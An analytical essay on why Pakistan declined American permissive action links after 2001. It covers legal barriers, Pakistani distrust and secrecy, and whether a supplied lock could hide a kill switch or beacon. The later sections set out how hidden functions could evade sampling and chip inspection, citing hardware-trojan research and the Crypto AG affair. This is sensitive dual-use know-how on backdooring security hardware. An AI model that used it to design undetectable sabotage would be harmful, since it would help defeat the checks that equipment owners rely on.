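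In their account of the 2001 decision, Sanger and Broad report a legal finding that aid to Pakistan's weapons programme would violate both American and international law, even if it was only protective gear. The administration then spent much of its $100 million on protective gear. The spending would be consistent with the finding if officials distinguished equipment for guarding sites and material from equipment for the weapons themselves, but Sanger and Broad do not report that they did.

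Congress wanted to help with more than physical security. In 2002 it passed a law making it American policy to work with India and Pakistan on "modern, effective systems" to protect nuclear devices from unauthorised use, accidental use and theft, with a target date of September 2003. PALs are designed to prevent unauthorised use. But the law also required any help to be consistent with the NPT, so it endorsed the aim without removing the legal obstacle.

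The Atomic Energy Act is stricter about information than the treaty. It protects "Restricted Data", a category of nuclear secrets that includes much of what engineers would need to explain about an American warhead. Section 144 lets the Secretary of Defense share some of it for purposes such as joint defence planning and training, none of which was likely to arise with Pakistan. The president may also authorise an exchange of data on the weapons themselves, but only if it is necessary to improve the other country's ability to design, develop or make nuclear weapons and that country has already made "substantial progress" in developing them. Only Britain met the "substantial progress" condition when Congress wrote it.

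The first condition was the more awkward for anyone who wanted to help Pakistan. To send data about a lock, the president would have had to find that the data would make Pakistan better at building nuclear weapons, which everybody in Washington wanted to avoid. The rules for selling non-nuclear parts of weapons, the natural category for a PAL, require the opposite, that the sale not contribute significantly to the buyer's ability to design or make weapons. As the Congressional Research Service summarises these provisions, an administration that wanted to supply both a lock and the instructions for fitting it would seem to have needed to meet both requirements.

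The president can exempt a cooperation agreement from the usual conditions if applying them would seriously harm non-proliferation or endanger the common defence. One of those conditions is that the recipient accept international inspections of all its peaceful nuclear work. Pakistan did not, and the Congressional Research Service found no precedent for waiving that condition. Export rules were another barrier. Pakistan's atomic energy commission and the A. Q. Khan laboratories were both on an American list of foreign organisations that needed special licences, so even cameras and sensors bound for their sites would probably have required approval. An administration can grant a licence and Congress can amend a statute, but changing Article I would take the agreement of the treaty's other members.

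### What a lock would teach

Some officials worried more about what Pakistan would learn. To fit a modern American lock properly, Pakistani engineers would need to understand how it connects to the parts around it, which would teach them something about the American warheads it was designed for. They might use that knowledge to improve their own weapons, and they or someone they told might also look for ways around the locks on American ones.

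The Clinton administration had already rejected sharing PALs with China in the early 1990s, for fear of improving Chinese warheads and revealing how American systems worked. China had been building nuclear weapons for almost thirty years. Pakistan was a newer nuclear state with more to learn, and it had a worse record of keeping secrets. China reportedly gave Pakistan the blueprints of a nuclear weapon, which Pakistan reportedly shared with Libya. Most of this became public only in 2004, but it gives a good deal of support to the officials who were cautious in 2001, because lock designs could have leaked the same way.

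Sechser's proposal avoids most of this danger, because a description of an early combination lock reveals very little about a modern warhead. But McDermott notes that the first locks attached to a weapon's circuitry were easy to "wire around". They would have been a poor defence against terrorists with a stolen weapon, the threat that most alarmed Washington in 2001.

Agnew's opinion deserves weight because he had run the laboratory that designed most of the warheads in question. The *Times* quotes his conclusion but not his reasons for thinking that a PAL reveals so little. If he meant the general principle of a coded switch, he was surely right, because that was public knowledge. But the fear of disclosure seems reasonable for the details of how a modern lock is built into a particular warhead, and a modern PAL is worth having because of those details.

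### Whether help rewards a country for building the bomb

Many countries could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to, partly because a country that builds them faces sanctions and gains no legal standing. If the United States then helps such a country look after its arsenal, the penalty shrinks and the weapons start to look accepted to other governments. Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, made the general point in *Foreign Affairs* a few months after the 1998 tests. To concede nuclear status to India and Pakistan, he wrote, "would break faith with those states that have forsworn a capability", and might tempt others to "blast their way into the ranks of the nuclear-weapons states". Talbott was writing about status rather than locks, but American help with the weapons would have come close to recognizing that status.

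Refusing help also carries risks. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, point out that the rules denying materials to would-be nuclear states make those that press on regardless more likely to build unsafe arsenals. A government that cannot openly buy materials or ask for help has to improvise. Washington can keep to the rules and hope the country gives up its weapons, attack it, or help make its weapons safer. Only the last option deals directly with an unsafe arsenal that is there to stay.

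Frketic and colleagues argued that their policy never conflicts with preventing proliferation, because it offers help only after a country has built its weapons. But if Washington always helps afterwards, a government still deciding whether to build can count on that help, and Agnew's promise to "anybody who joins the club" would make the expectation explicit. Collins and colleagues were franker about the conflict. They asked whether it would be hypocritical to preach non-proliferation while helping proliferators, and answered mainly by describing the alternatives, a catastrophic accident or a weapon in terrorist hands. Sechser similarly argued that an accidental nuclear war would damage non-proliferation more than a small programme of safety assistance would.

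The size of the reward also matters. A government is very unlikely to build a bomb to obtain a lock for it, and a set of PALs would have been poor compensation for Pakistan's years under sanctions. By late 2001, the United States had lifted those sanctions because it needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban, and billions of dollars in aid followed. Other governments could already take this as evidence that Washington forgives proliferators. PALs would have added little to that evidence, especially if the transfer had stayed secret.

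The objection was stronger in 1998. The Clinton administration still hoped to make Pakistan give up its weapons, and offering to help look after them would have undercut that demand. Even so, help with security was under discussion before the September 2001 attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons and Ballistic Missile Proliferation in India and Pakistan* (2000) listed technical assistance for safer arsenals as one of four broad approaches open to the government, alongside more pressure, more incentives and no change. The Bush administration gave up hope of disarming Pakistan, which removed the main diplomatic reason for holding back. In the 2002 law, Congress tried to separate help from recognition, and its negotiators recorded that talks on securing the weapons would not imply that either India or Pakistan was a nuclear-weapon state.

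### Whether locked weapons leave the bunker sooner

The political scientist Peter Feaver and other specialists in nuclear command have worried that locks could make a confrontation more dangerous even as they make each weapon safer. A government keeps its warheads apart from its missiles partly because it fears what a rogue officer or a thief could do with a complete weapon. A lock reduces that fear, so the government may assemble its weapons earlier in a crisis and spread them among more units, closer to the border. Weapons there are exposed to accidents, to capture and to the temptation to fire them before the enemy destroys them. A lock does little to prevent accidents and nothing to reduce that temptation.

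American history gives some support to the idea that PALs encourage deployment, since a promise of wider deployment helped win over officers who disliked them. Encouraging deployment would also have run against Washington's aims in South Asia. After the 1998 tests, the United States pressed India and Pakistan not to deploy nuclear weapons, and the 2002 law repeated the demand in the same provision that called for protection against unauthorised use. If PALs make deployment more attractive, those two demands conflict. The Congressional Research Service noticed the conflict and chose to study only measures that protect sites and materials, not those that make the weapons themselves safer.

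McDermott calls the fear "merely speculative" and adds that storing the weapons in pieces would not stop Pakistan from deploying them quickly if it wanted to. She relies partly on General Kidwai's assurance that Pakistan would make its decisions rationally, but this is weak support because dispersing weapons under threat of attack can be rational. Her stronger point is that whether a lock would change Pakistani behaviour depends on why Pakistan kept its weapons in pieces and what would make it stop.

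If Pakistan's leaders mainly feared their own subordinates, a lock would remove their chief reason for caution, and the objection that locks would make them more willing to move their weapons would be strong. But they also feared an Indian attack on the storage sites, and in a war that fear would push them to assemble and scatter the weapons with or without locks. Locks would then have little effect on when the weapons left the bunkers, but would make them much safer afterwards. This second account seems closer to what is known of Pakistani planning in 2001. The objection carries more weight early in a crisis, when leaders still have a choice and might move weapons only to draw attention abroad, because a lock would make that seem less risky.

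The security measures that the United States did support raise a similar problem over storage. The Congressional Research Service observes that the best protection against theft is to gather weapons and material at a few strongly guarded sites, but that this makes them easier to destroy in a surprise attack. Russia could accept that advice because it was not worried about such an attack. Pakistan was worried, and a lock is attractive to a country that needs to keep its weapons scattered because it stays with the weapon and does not depend on a guarded building.

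### Sharing the idea without the device

A government that rejects the transfer of hardware might still explain how a lock works. Export controls and the rules on selling weapon parts would then hardly matter, because only advice would cross a border. The ban on releasing Restricted Data would still apply, since it covers conversations as well as blueprints. So would Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose phrase "in any way" covers advice as well as devices. These restrictions are less of an obstacle to sharing general principles. The Congressional Research Service notes that basic information on permissive action links (PALs) is publicly available and that sharing it requires no access to anyone's weapons.

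The Congressional Research Service judged that India and Pakistan had probably exhausted the public sources by 2005, so Americans could lawfully tell Pakistani engineers little that they had not already read. The engineers still lacked advice on their own design, such as whether a particular switch in a particular place would resist tampering. Giving such advice comes much closer to helping with the manufacture of a warhead.

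Negative guidance, which Americans used with France, is one way to keep the advice narrow. The other side's scientists describe their own approach, and the Americans tell them only whether they are on the right track. This protects American designs better than a lecture would, but not completely, because someone who hears enough answers can work out part of what the adviser knows. Pakistan, unlike France, also legally counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Even a brief confirmation that a Pakistani design was sound would have been assistance to such a state.

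The fear of giving away American secrets therefore applies mainly to hardware and detailed designs, and hardly at all to general ideas. The worry about rewarding proliferation depends less on the form of the help, because other governments will notice that Washington helped. Sechser's plan to declassify old mechanisms would reduce that worry somewhat, because publishing the information for everyone would not favour any particular country.

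Concerns about early deployment apply to advice as much as to devices. If American hints helped Pakistan build a good lock, its commanders would gain the same reason to take weapons out of storage. That reason might even be stronger, because they would be more likely to trust a lock their own engineers had built than one from Washington.

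## Pakistan's reasons for declining American devices

Pakistani officials were open to some American help. In the late 1990s some of them had reportedly asked for it, and in 2001 the SPD accepted Powell's offer of training. But they refused equipment that would sit in or near a warhead, for four reasons that writers on the case often reduce to fear of a kill switch. An American lock might disarm Pakistan in a war with India. It might show Washington where the weapons were. Fitting it would mean describing Pakistani warheads to American engineers. And any sign of American control over the bomb would do the government serious political damage at home. Even a lock with no hidden functions would have required the design details and embarrassed the government.

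Pakistan's case against American devices comes mainly from four soldiers. Musharraf made the alliance with Washington, Kidwai ran the SPD, and Feroz Khan worked under him. Mahmud Ali Durrani, a retired major general, interviewed officials in Washington and Pakistan for *Pakistan's Strategic Thinking and the Role of Nuclear Weapons* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2004). Khan writes directly about PALs. The other three speak mostly about deterrence, secrecy and foreign access, so readers often have to infer their views on American locks.

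### Twenty-five years of distrust

Pakistani officers remembered two wars in which their American ally had let them down. Durrani writes that the 1965 war with India left Pakistan disillusioned with the United States. In 1971 neither the United States nor China could stop India from helping East Pakistan break away and become Bangladesh. Pakistan tried to make more of its own conventional arms after 1965, and it set out to build a nuclear bomb after India's 1974 nuclear test.

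The United States tried from the mid-1970s onward to stop Pakistan from building a bomb, and according to Khan every attempt failed. Congress passed the Glenn and Symington amendments in 1977 and the Pressler amendment, aimed at Pakistan alone, in 1985. Pakistan hid its programme partly to avoid triggering these laws and losing American aid. Khan says the Western allies abandoned Pakistan politically after the war against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan and "slapped" it with sanctions. By the time Powell offered help, the people who ran the programme had spent about 25 years hiding it from the Americans.

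Pakistan had also spent 20 years preparing for an air raid. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan quickly concluded that India would do the same to the enrichment plant at Kahuta, and it put air and ground defences around the site. It later added more layers of security to keep out spies and reporters. Khan believes that India planned Brass Tacks, a huge military exercise in the winter of 1986–87, as a pretext for striking Kahuta.

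American talk of taking the weapons by force made Pakistan more wary of American help. In the *New Yorker* of 5 November 2001, less than a week after Powell's public offer, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that an undercover Pentagon unit, which trained to find and disarm foreign nuclear weapons, had explored plans for an operation in Pakistan. Khan cites the article as an example of writing that convinced Pakistanis they must protect their programme "as much from allies as from hostile groups". The SPD may have settled its answer to Powell before the article appeared, but it weighed all later American help with such reports in mind.

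In November 2007 the *Washington Post* described secret contingency plans to safeguard the weapons if they were at risk of falling into the wrong hands, according to AFP's *US has secret plans to safeguard Pakistan's nukes* (2007). Two years later Hersh wrote that the Obama administration was negotiating "highly sensitive" understandings that would let American units add to the arsenal's security. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Hersh Rings the Bell on Pakistan's Nukes* (2009) contrasts this with repeated American statements that Washington had no intention of seizing anything. Michael Krepon, an American specialist on South Asia whom Khan quotes with approval, was not sure that seizure plans existed. He thought carrying them out "would result in multiple mushroom clouds" and that even talking about them was a bad idea.

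The American plans that the *Post* described were for the collapse of the Pakistani state, not for disarming a working one, and in the more optimistic scenario Pakistan's own military would have helped. But a Pakistani general could not see the plans. He had to decide whether to let American equipment near the warheads knowing only that, according to American newspapers, the United States had also considered seizing them.

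### A weapon that might fail in a war with India

Pakistan's objection to a kill switch starts from the purpose of its weapons, which officials told Durrani was to deter aggression. They would not promise never to use the weapons first, because a neighbour with stronger conventional forces might take the promise as permission to attack. Durrani quotes the British strategist Michael Quinlan: "Weapons deter by the possibility of their use and by no other route."

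Kidwai reasoned similarly at a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace conference in 2015, where he said that nuclear weapons had made war in South Asia "near redundant" as an instrument of policy. He also complained that the "lesser issues" of command and control and of weapons falling into the wrong hands had "hi-jacked" the debate over Pakistan's short-range weapons. A PAL addresses those issues, and a Pakistani officer who shared Kidwai's priorities would not have accepted much risk to deterrence to get one.

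A hidden switch would have put deterrence at risk even without American hostility. Washington might have had no wish to disarm Pakistan in peacetime, but in a war with India its most urgent aim would be to prevent a nuclear explosion. It had already put pressure on Pakistan during the Kargil fighting of 1999. An American president could turn off the weapons for reasons that most of the world would applaud, leaving Pakistan to face an invading army without the means it had built to stop one. Even an unused switch could weaken deterrence, because India would have less reason to fear Pakistani warheads if it believed that Washington could disable them.

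However likely it was that such a function could be hidden, Pakistani planners would have had to rely on American assurances when the two countries' interests differed most.

There is less direct evidence that Pakistani officials declined the devices for fear of a kill switch than the fame of the idea suggests. Sanger and Broad made the suspicion widely known, but they reported it second-hand. Khan discusses PALs at some length and never mentions a kill switch. He calls the technology that the SPD declined "intrusive", which could well cover one, and as a retired brigadier writing for an American journal he had some reason to be tactful. But his testimony, the most direct from any named Pakistani, is mainly about secrets.

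### Where the weapons are

Officials told Durrani that the problems they faced in managing nuclear relations with India included gaps in surveillance and early warning, short missile flight times, and the vulnerability of the weapons while Pakistan's forces were still taking shape. With so little warning, Pakistan depended even more on keeping its storage sites secret. Lewis thinks Pakistan almost certainly uses concealment and deception to hide them, and that American intelligence probably does not know the number or location of the weapons with much confidence. A former American official told the *Washington Post* in 2007, "We can't say with absolute certainty that we know where they all are."

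There is little evidence that Pakistanis feared a locating beacon inside a lock, but a lock could endanger the secrecy of warhead locations even without one. Somebody has to install a lock, test it and replace its batteries. If American technicians did the work, they would have to go to the warheads or have the warheads brought to them. If Pakistanis did it, they would still be discussing storage and maintenance with foreign engineers. Khan's list of the dangers any nuclear programme faces from its own staff includes a spy who helps an outside attacker by revealing a site's location. Regular contact with American engineers would have given such a person an easy way to pass on that information.

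By Khan's account, Pakistan's willingness to accept foreign equipment depended largely on how far it would be from the weapons. Pakistan was always keen, he writes, to get detection equipment for seaports, airports and border crossings, but was unlikely to allow foreign-made sensors into any of its sensitive sites. He suggested putting American radiation monitors on the main bridges over the Indus, where they could detect smuggled material, and perhaps suicide bombers' explosives, without revealing where the warheads were. This favours the Foreign Office's account of where the American equipment went. However, Khan was describing a general attitude, and the SPD may have made exceptions without making them public.

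### Describing the warhead to Americans

A modern PAL has to fit the weapon it protects. According to interviews with Khan and with Neil Joeck, an American expert on South Asia's nuclear forces, the Americans needed broad details of the Pakistani design to customise a PAL, but the Pakistanis wanted only the general concept, which their own engineers could then apply.

Even broad details of the warheads would have helped outsiders estimate the size of Pakistan's arsenal. They usually do this by dividing its stock of plutonium and enriched uranium by the amount each weapon needs. Lewis writes that the answer can vary by a factor of three or four, depending on assumptions about production and the amount in each weapon, and that Pakistan seems to have worked hard to reduce that amount. An American engineer who knew roughly how the warheads were built could have estimated the amount per weapon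 with much less guesswork. Pakistan keeps the total secret. When the moderator at the 2015 conference asked Kidwai for a ballpark figure, he replied, "Take a guess." He told another questioner that Pakistan had a deliberate policy of ambiguity and that no government would abandon it by publishing numbers.

Negative guidance would have made this problem worse. It protects the adviser's secrets, but the side asking for advice has to describe its own plans first, and the French apparently revealed significant design information when they took American advice. France could accept that with an ally, but Pakistan would have been giving the same kind of information to a government that had only just lifted sanctions on it. Lewis presumes that Pakistan's leaders were reluctant to supply documents or scientists for such conversations.

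Lewis suggests that this everyday concern about national secrets, rather than the kill switch that dominated public discussion, may have held Pakistani officials back. This explanation fits Khan's testimony better than fear of a kill switch does. The concern is also harder for a supplier to address. Washington could, in principle, have invited Pakistani engineers to take a sample lock apart and look for hidden functions, but Pakistan would still have needed to describe its warhead.

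Durrani drew the same boundary while arguing for more cooperation. He wanted Pakistan to learn technologies, systems and procedures from the American departments of Energy and Defense, but specified that the purpose was not "to open Pakistani military secrets to a foreign power". He recommended American help in writing security procedures and American money for a special guard force, and he thought Pakistan should be more open about how it screens its staff. He also wanted American help with training at non-military nuclear sites, provided it was not "overly intrusive".

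His openness put him in a minority. The Western officials and scholars he consulted overwhelmingly wanted more transparency from Pakistan, but most of the Pakistani scholars preferred opacity, and he observed that transparency runs counter to military thinking everywhere. Although he had access to the highest level of the SPD, he could not directly evaluate the safety of the weapons and had to report what scientists and users told him. The SPD was not going to brief American engineers on weapons that it did not let a retired Pakistani general evaluate.

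### The cost at home

In a televised address on 19 September 2001, Musharraf explained why Pakistan would side with Washington against the Taliban, and named the country's nuclear and missile assets among the things that a wrong decision could endanger. Having defended the alliance as a way to keep the weapons safe, he could hardly have let the public learn that Americans had put devices inside them.

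Musharraf faced a public that revered the bomb and the people who built it. Durrani calls the senior scientists "virtual heroes". When A. Q. Khan confessed on national television in February 2004 to having sold nuclear technology, many Pakistanis believed he was heroically taking the blame for others, especially the military. Religious parties were also gaining ground. In the October 2002 elections, their alliance won enough seats to dominate the governments of two of the four provinces.

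The danger went beyond elections. Durrani thought that the attempts on Musharraf's life were a consequence of joining the fight against terrorism, and Musharraf himself said that junior members of the army and the air force had taken part. A leak about American devices in the warheads would have given such men a strong argument to use within the armed forces, the one institution the government could not do without.

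The press reacted sharply to much less than that. Reports in 2009 of talks about enriched uranium drew outraged editorials, and Lewis quotes the phrase "nuclear surrender" from them. When the *Times* disclosed the aid programme two years earlier, the Foreign Office quickly said that Pakistan's "red lines" on nuclear cooperation had always been clear, Dawn reported.

Pakistan was concerned about how accepting American locks would look, so a harmless lock would have done as much political damage as a sabotaged one. This concern makes Pakistani statements about the programme harder to trust, because an official who had accepted more American help than he admitted would also have had a strong incentive to talk about red lines.

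### How help could make the weapons less safe

Sanger and Broad describe a debate in Washington over whether Pakistan's secrecy had undercut the aid. In 2010, Lewis was more worried that the aid might increase the fears behind that secrecy. If Pakistanis came to see the aid as a "Trojan horse", a gift meant to compromise the arsenal, they might respond by handling the weapons more dangerously.

Lewis considers Pakistan's weapons about as secure in peacetime as human fallibility allows, but he argues that American aid could make them less secure in a crisis with India. If Pakistani officials believe their consultations with the Americans have revealed the storage sites, they will fear an American attempt to seize the arsenal as well as an Indian first strike, and will feel pressure to assemble the weapons early and move them. Theft, accident and unauthorised use, which the aid was meant to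 guard against, all become more likely once the weapons leave the bunkers.

He also raises the extreme possibility that Pakistan routinely keeps a few assembled weapons "out of the count" as insurance against a surprise attack. Fences and staff checks elsewhere in the system would not protect those weapons.

Lewis is warning about incentives, and he offers no evidence that Pakistan ever did this. The closest example is the *Washington Post*'s disputed report that Pakistan moved critical components in September 2001. If the report was accurate, fear of Americans had already affected where Pakistan kept its weapons before any aid arrived. Khan feared a milder version of the same effect, in which alarm over American intervention would lead Pakistan to prepare against foreigners when it should be working on internal threats.

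Both men therefore advised restraint. Khan wanted the United States to share its own experience, including its mishaps, and to help with generic training. Lewis thought that the United States should respect Pakistan's limits, plan for the assistance to end and avoid sounding more worried about the weapons than Pakistan was. He saw no need to give Pakistan detailed design information on PALs. He wrote that at some point more fences and guards would create a great deal of suspicion while adding little security.

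The tone that Lewis warned against clearly annoyed Kidwai. At the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2015, he called nuclear security in Pakistan "a non-issue". He told his largely foreign audience that they had their own technical means of checking, "but you might also take my solemn word for it."

### Abbottabad and after

In May 2011 American commandos flew into Pakistan, killed Osama bin Laden in the garrison town of Abbottabad and left, apparently without any Pakistani response. Western commentators asked whether an army that had missed all this could protect its nuclear weapons from terrorists. According to *Alliance is Unstable, Not Pakistan's Nukes* (Dalton and Perkovich, 2011), people in Islamabad instead asked whether the Americans could raid the arsenal in the same way. The journalist Kamran Khan had the United States in mind when he asked on his nightly television programme,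 "What is the guarantee that our strategic assets and security installations are safe?"

Within days of the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the army's corps commanders met, signalled that they would like all American military and intelligence personnel out of the country, and reaffirmed that the arsenal would be secure against both American and Indian threats. Dalton and Perkovich consider the fear of an American seizure unfounded, since killing one man in a house is far simpler than capturing weapons and material from several heavily guarded facilities. Their judgement of what American forces could do is persuasive, but the raid had also shown that those forces could arrive unannounced once they knew where to go, which gave Pakistan one more reason to keep the arsenal's locations secret.

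A later version of the suspicion is that the Americans already control the arsenal. In 2025 John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer, said in a widely shared video clip that Pakistan's government had placed the arsenal under an American general, according to Business Today's *'Pak's nukes under US control...'* (2025). He was more guarded in a later interview, saying he had been told unofficially while stationed in Pakistan in 2002 that the Pentagon controlled the weapons because Musharraf had handed them over, according to Rediff's *Musharraf gave control of Pak's nukes to US* (2025).

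This is hearsay, and it conflicts with much better evidence. Pakistan would not tell Washington where it had installed American detectors. Five years after Kiriakou heard the story, a former American official admitted that his government could not be sure where all the warheads were, and no general could command weapons without knowing where they were.

Business Today printed no Pakistani reply to Kiriakou. Islamabad did respond to a separate claim that India had hit a reported nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills during the fighting of 2025. The Foreign Office spokesman, Tahir Andrabi, said that "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised", according to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills* (2026). He was answering a retired Indian commander and did not address American control. Still, Pakistani governments had to expect stories like Kiriakou's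 from any visible American role, and an American device in the warheads would have made such stories much harder to deny.

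## Could a supplied lock hide a kill switch or a beacon?

Pakistani officers' historical and political reasons for distrusting an American lock do not show that anyone could have hidden a backdoor in one. A kill switch looks technically feasible, though most versions would have been awkward to use. A locating beacon looks much harder. Inspection would have protected Pakistan against some kinds of tampering but hardly at all against others.

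### Disabling a weapon through its own lock

A PAL already contains a switch that keeps the weapon from arming, so a saboteur would only have to change when it does so. If a weapon stayed locked in wartime, its crew would probably suspect a mistyped number, a wrong code from headquarters or a damaged cable. American locks also shut down by design after too many wrong entries, and Sanger and Broad write that some then set off a small explosion that ruins the warhead. A sabotaged lock could do the same, and Pakistan might never learn whether the cause was sabotage, a fault or its own mistake.

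Peacetime tests would not settle the matter either. A lock could open every time engineers entered the right code and still stay shut when the supplier wanted it to.

Most people imagine a kill switch as something triggered by a signal from far away. It needs a receiver in the weapon, enough power to keep that receiver listening for years, and a path by which the signal can reach it. The path is the hardest part, because a warhead sits inside a metal casing, and the concrete and earth around a bunker block most radio signals. Disabling a warhead in storage would also have gained Washington little, because Pakistan kept its weapons in pieces. These obstacles shrink in a war, when crews assemble the weapons and drive them into the open. But the sender would still have to reach launchers scattered at unknown places, and the receiver would need an antenna or something that works as one, which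 would be fairly conspicuous in a lock.

A hidden command would reach the lock more easily by cable than by radio. If Washington had also supplied the portable unit used to enter the code, Pakistani crews could have unknowingly delivered the command when they plugged it in. Somebody would first have had to get the command into the unit, perhaps during a repair or a software update. Pakistan could have prevented this by building its own code-entry equipment.

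A kill switch built into the lock as a condition needs no signal. The designer could make the lock stop working after a certain date, or in circumstances that arise in real use but not in a test. Date faults can even arise by accident, and a cryptographic processor that American engineers put into their own weapons in 1997 had a potential Year 2000 problem. Choosing the date would be difficult, because nobody designing a lock in 2001 could know when Pakistan would next go to war, and a lock that failed too early would reveal the sabotage. A condition tied to real use would avoid that problem, but it would disable the weapons in every war, whether or not Washington wanted them disabled.

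A master code is a number that works whatever code the owner has set. Some American locks already accept more than one kind of code, including one that disables the weapon, and an extra number would leave very little trace in the hardware. However, somebody has to enter the master code at the weapon. It would have been most useful to a raiding party like the one Hersh described in 2001, but soldiers who had fought their way to a warhead would have had other ways to disable it. A master code that opened the lock would have been more dangerous than one that disabled the weapon, because anyone who obtained the number could arm a stolen weapon.

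A supplier that keeps a lock's ordinary codes doesn't need a hidden kill switch to control the weapon. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory, but Russia controlled the electronic locks on the weapons. Pakistan could have avoided that position by setting its own codes, provided that the factory codes then stopped working.

The functions a saboteur could most easily hide in a lock are also the least useful. A condition built into the lock is easy to deliver but cannot respond to events. Washington could choose its moment with a remote command, but getting that command to the lock is hard.

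### What a beacon would need

Sanger and Broad report deep suspicion in Pakistan's military that the secret goal of the American programme was to learn how to locate the arsenal and, if necessary, disable it. That suspicion was about the whole programme rather than the locks in particular, and a lock inside a warhead would have been a poor place for a transmitter.

A kill switch can sit idle for years, but a beacon uses energy every time it transmits, and a long-lived battery might power a few short bursts. To get through a metal casing, the signal would need an antenna on the outside or an opening in the metal, and it would then have to get out of the bunker. Pakistan could have made this harder still by keeping each warhead in a closed metal container. It could also have used a receiver to listen for transmissions, since a beacon is the one hidden function that an owner can detect in operation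 without opening anything.

Warheads would be most vulnerable to a hidden beacon while being moved. A beacon that stayed silent until the warhead came into the open could report a convoy's position, and perhaps the location of the tunnel it had just left. Pakistan relied on moving its weapons in a crisis, so even a beacon that worked only on the road would have been a serious threat, though it would still have had to transmit through the casing.

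The equipment that Pakistan accepted would have been a better hiding place for a beacon than a lock. Radiation monitors and surveillance cameras usually run on mains power, stand at gates or on walls, and often have a link to a control room. The SPD did not tell the Americans where it installed the detectors, but a transmitter inside one could have revealed its location. Perhaps the SPD kept the detectors well away from the weapons, as Khan's account implies, or examined them first, or thought the risk small. That it installed them suggests that fear of a beacon alone was not enough to rule out American equipment.

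### How much opening the locks would reveal

Pakistan could have asked to take some of the locks apart. Suppose Washington delivers 100 locks, of which five contain a hidden function, and Pakistani engineers open 20 chosen at random. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose also that they recognise every altered lock they open. They miss the tampering only if all five altered locks are among the 80 they leave closed, and the probability of that is

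80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32.

So they have about a 68% chance of finding at least one altered lock. To raise that above 95%, they would have to open 45 locks. Thorough inspection usually ruins the device, so Pakistan would lose almost half the delivery.

Now suppose that the engineers recognise an altered lock only half the time. The 20 opened locks include no altered one about 32% of the time, exactly one about 42%, and two or more about 26%. The engineers miss a single altered lock half the time, both of a pair a quarter of the time, and so on, so their overall chance of discovering the tampering falls to about 41%. Opening 45 locks would raise it only to about 72%.

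The supplier's purpose matters as much as these percentages. Five altered locks would have been nearly useless as kill switches, because the other 95 weapons would still have worked. To disarm Pakistan in a war, Washington would have had to alter most of the locks, and the engineers would then have had a chance to notice the alteration in most of the locks they opened. Five beacons would have been much more useful, since they might have revealed five storage sites. Random sampling is therefore a better defence against kill switches than against beacons, as long as the engineers can recognise an altered lock.

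If the flaw is in the common design, opening more locks adds little, because all 100 are identical and the hidden function looks like an ordinary part of the circuit. Engineers who misunderstand the circuit in the first lock will very probably misunderstand it in the twentieth, so if they have an even chance of seeing through the design, they still have roughly an even chance after opening 20 copies. They would do better to spend more time on one lock or to obtain the design documents, but the documents would come from the supplier they distrust. Copies of a computer program or an AI model raise the same difficulty.

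An early mechanical combination lock would have been easier to trust, because a competent engineer can work out what each part does. But the features that make a modern PAL harder to bypass also make it harder for a buyer to check.

### Recent work on detecting tampered chips

Finding a hidden function in a chip remains slow and uncertain. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (Thummala, Winton and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary acceptance tests are quick but offer almost no protection against a change that leaves the chip's normal behaviour intact. Methods such as X-ray scanning, or stripping a chip layer by layer, give much better evidence, but they take days to weeks per device and need specialised laboratories, so buyers apply them only to small samples. At a week each, 20 locks with one chip apiece would occupy a laboratory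 for 20 weeks. The usual methods also need a trusted reference, either a chip known to be clean or the original layout, and without one, interpreting the results becomes subjective.

Thummala and colleagues propose a faster test. They record a chip's power consumption while it runs a standard task, train a machine-learning model on the records of untampered chips, and flag any chip that departs from the pattern. The method does not damage the chip, and it could help a buyer who suspects that a few units in a batch differ from the rest. It would do little if the design of every lock that Pakistan received included the same hidden function, because the model would learn the altered behaviour as normal.

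Even close inspection of a chip can mislead. Most chips are built from small standard blocks called cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used published electron microscope images of four chips to compare cells that have the same width but do different jobs. Their method could not tell apart five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre chip, which had the finest features. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometre chip had several near-matches. Many of the closest pairs were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it.

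They then swapped cells in the layout of a small processor, two in a 28-nanometre version and three in a 65-nanometre version. The altered processor treated every program as if it had the highest level of access. They worked on design files and did not manufacture the altered chips, but the swapped cells would have looked right in the kind of image that inspectors use.

The result applies only partly to a lock from 2001. Chips of that time had coarser features than any of the four, which generally makes inspection easier. Electrical tests or more expensive microscopy, which Dorschel and colleagues did not try, might also expose a swap. The change to their processor would become apparent as soon as a program used access it should not have had, and they expect that a change that stayed dormant until a trigger would need many more replaced cells. In one respect, though, Pakistan's case would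 have been harder. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the original design is trustworthy and that someone tampers with it on the way to the factory, so an inspector can compare the finished chip with that design. Pakistan would have had only the supplier's word that the design was trustworthy.

Even if the locks had arrived without a kill switch or beacon, someone could have added one later during repairs or in a replacement part. Thummala and colleagues consider programming, repair and refurbishment the most likely stages for tampering with a chip's software, because legitimate reprogramming can hide the change. Pakistan would have had to repeat its checks for as long as it depended on American maintenance.

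### Crypto AG

American intelligence had sold governments security equipment with hidden weaknesses, and Pakistan was among the customers. Crypto AG was a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which governments use to protect diplomatic and military messages. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes how the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company in June 1970 for about $7 million and took half each. The CIA bought out the Germans in 1994, so it was the sole owner when Powell offered Pakistan help with its nuclear security.

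The evidence for this is unusually good. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, the journalists who exposed the operation in February 2020 had a leaked 96-page CIA history and an oral history by German intelligence officers. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, found no reason to doubt that the CIA history was authentic, although it identified errors about Switzerland in the document.

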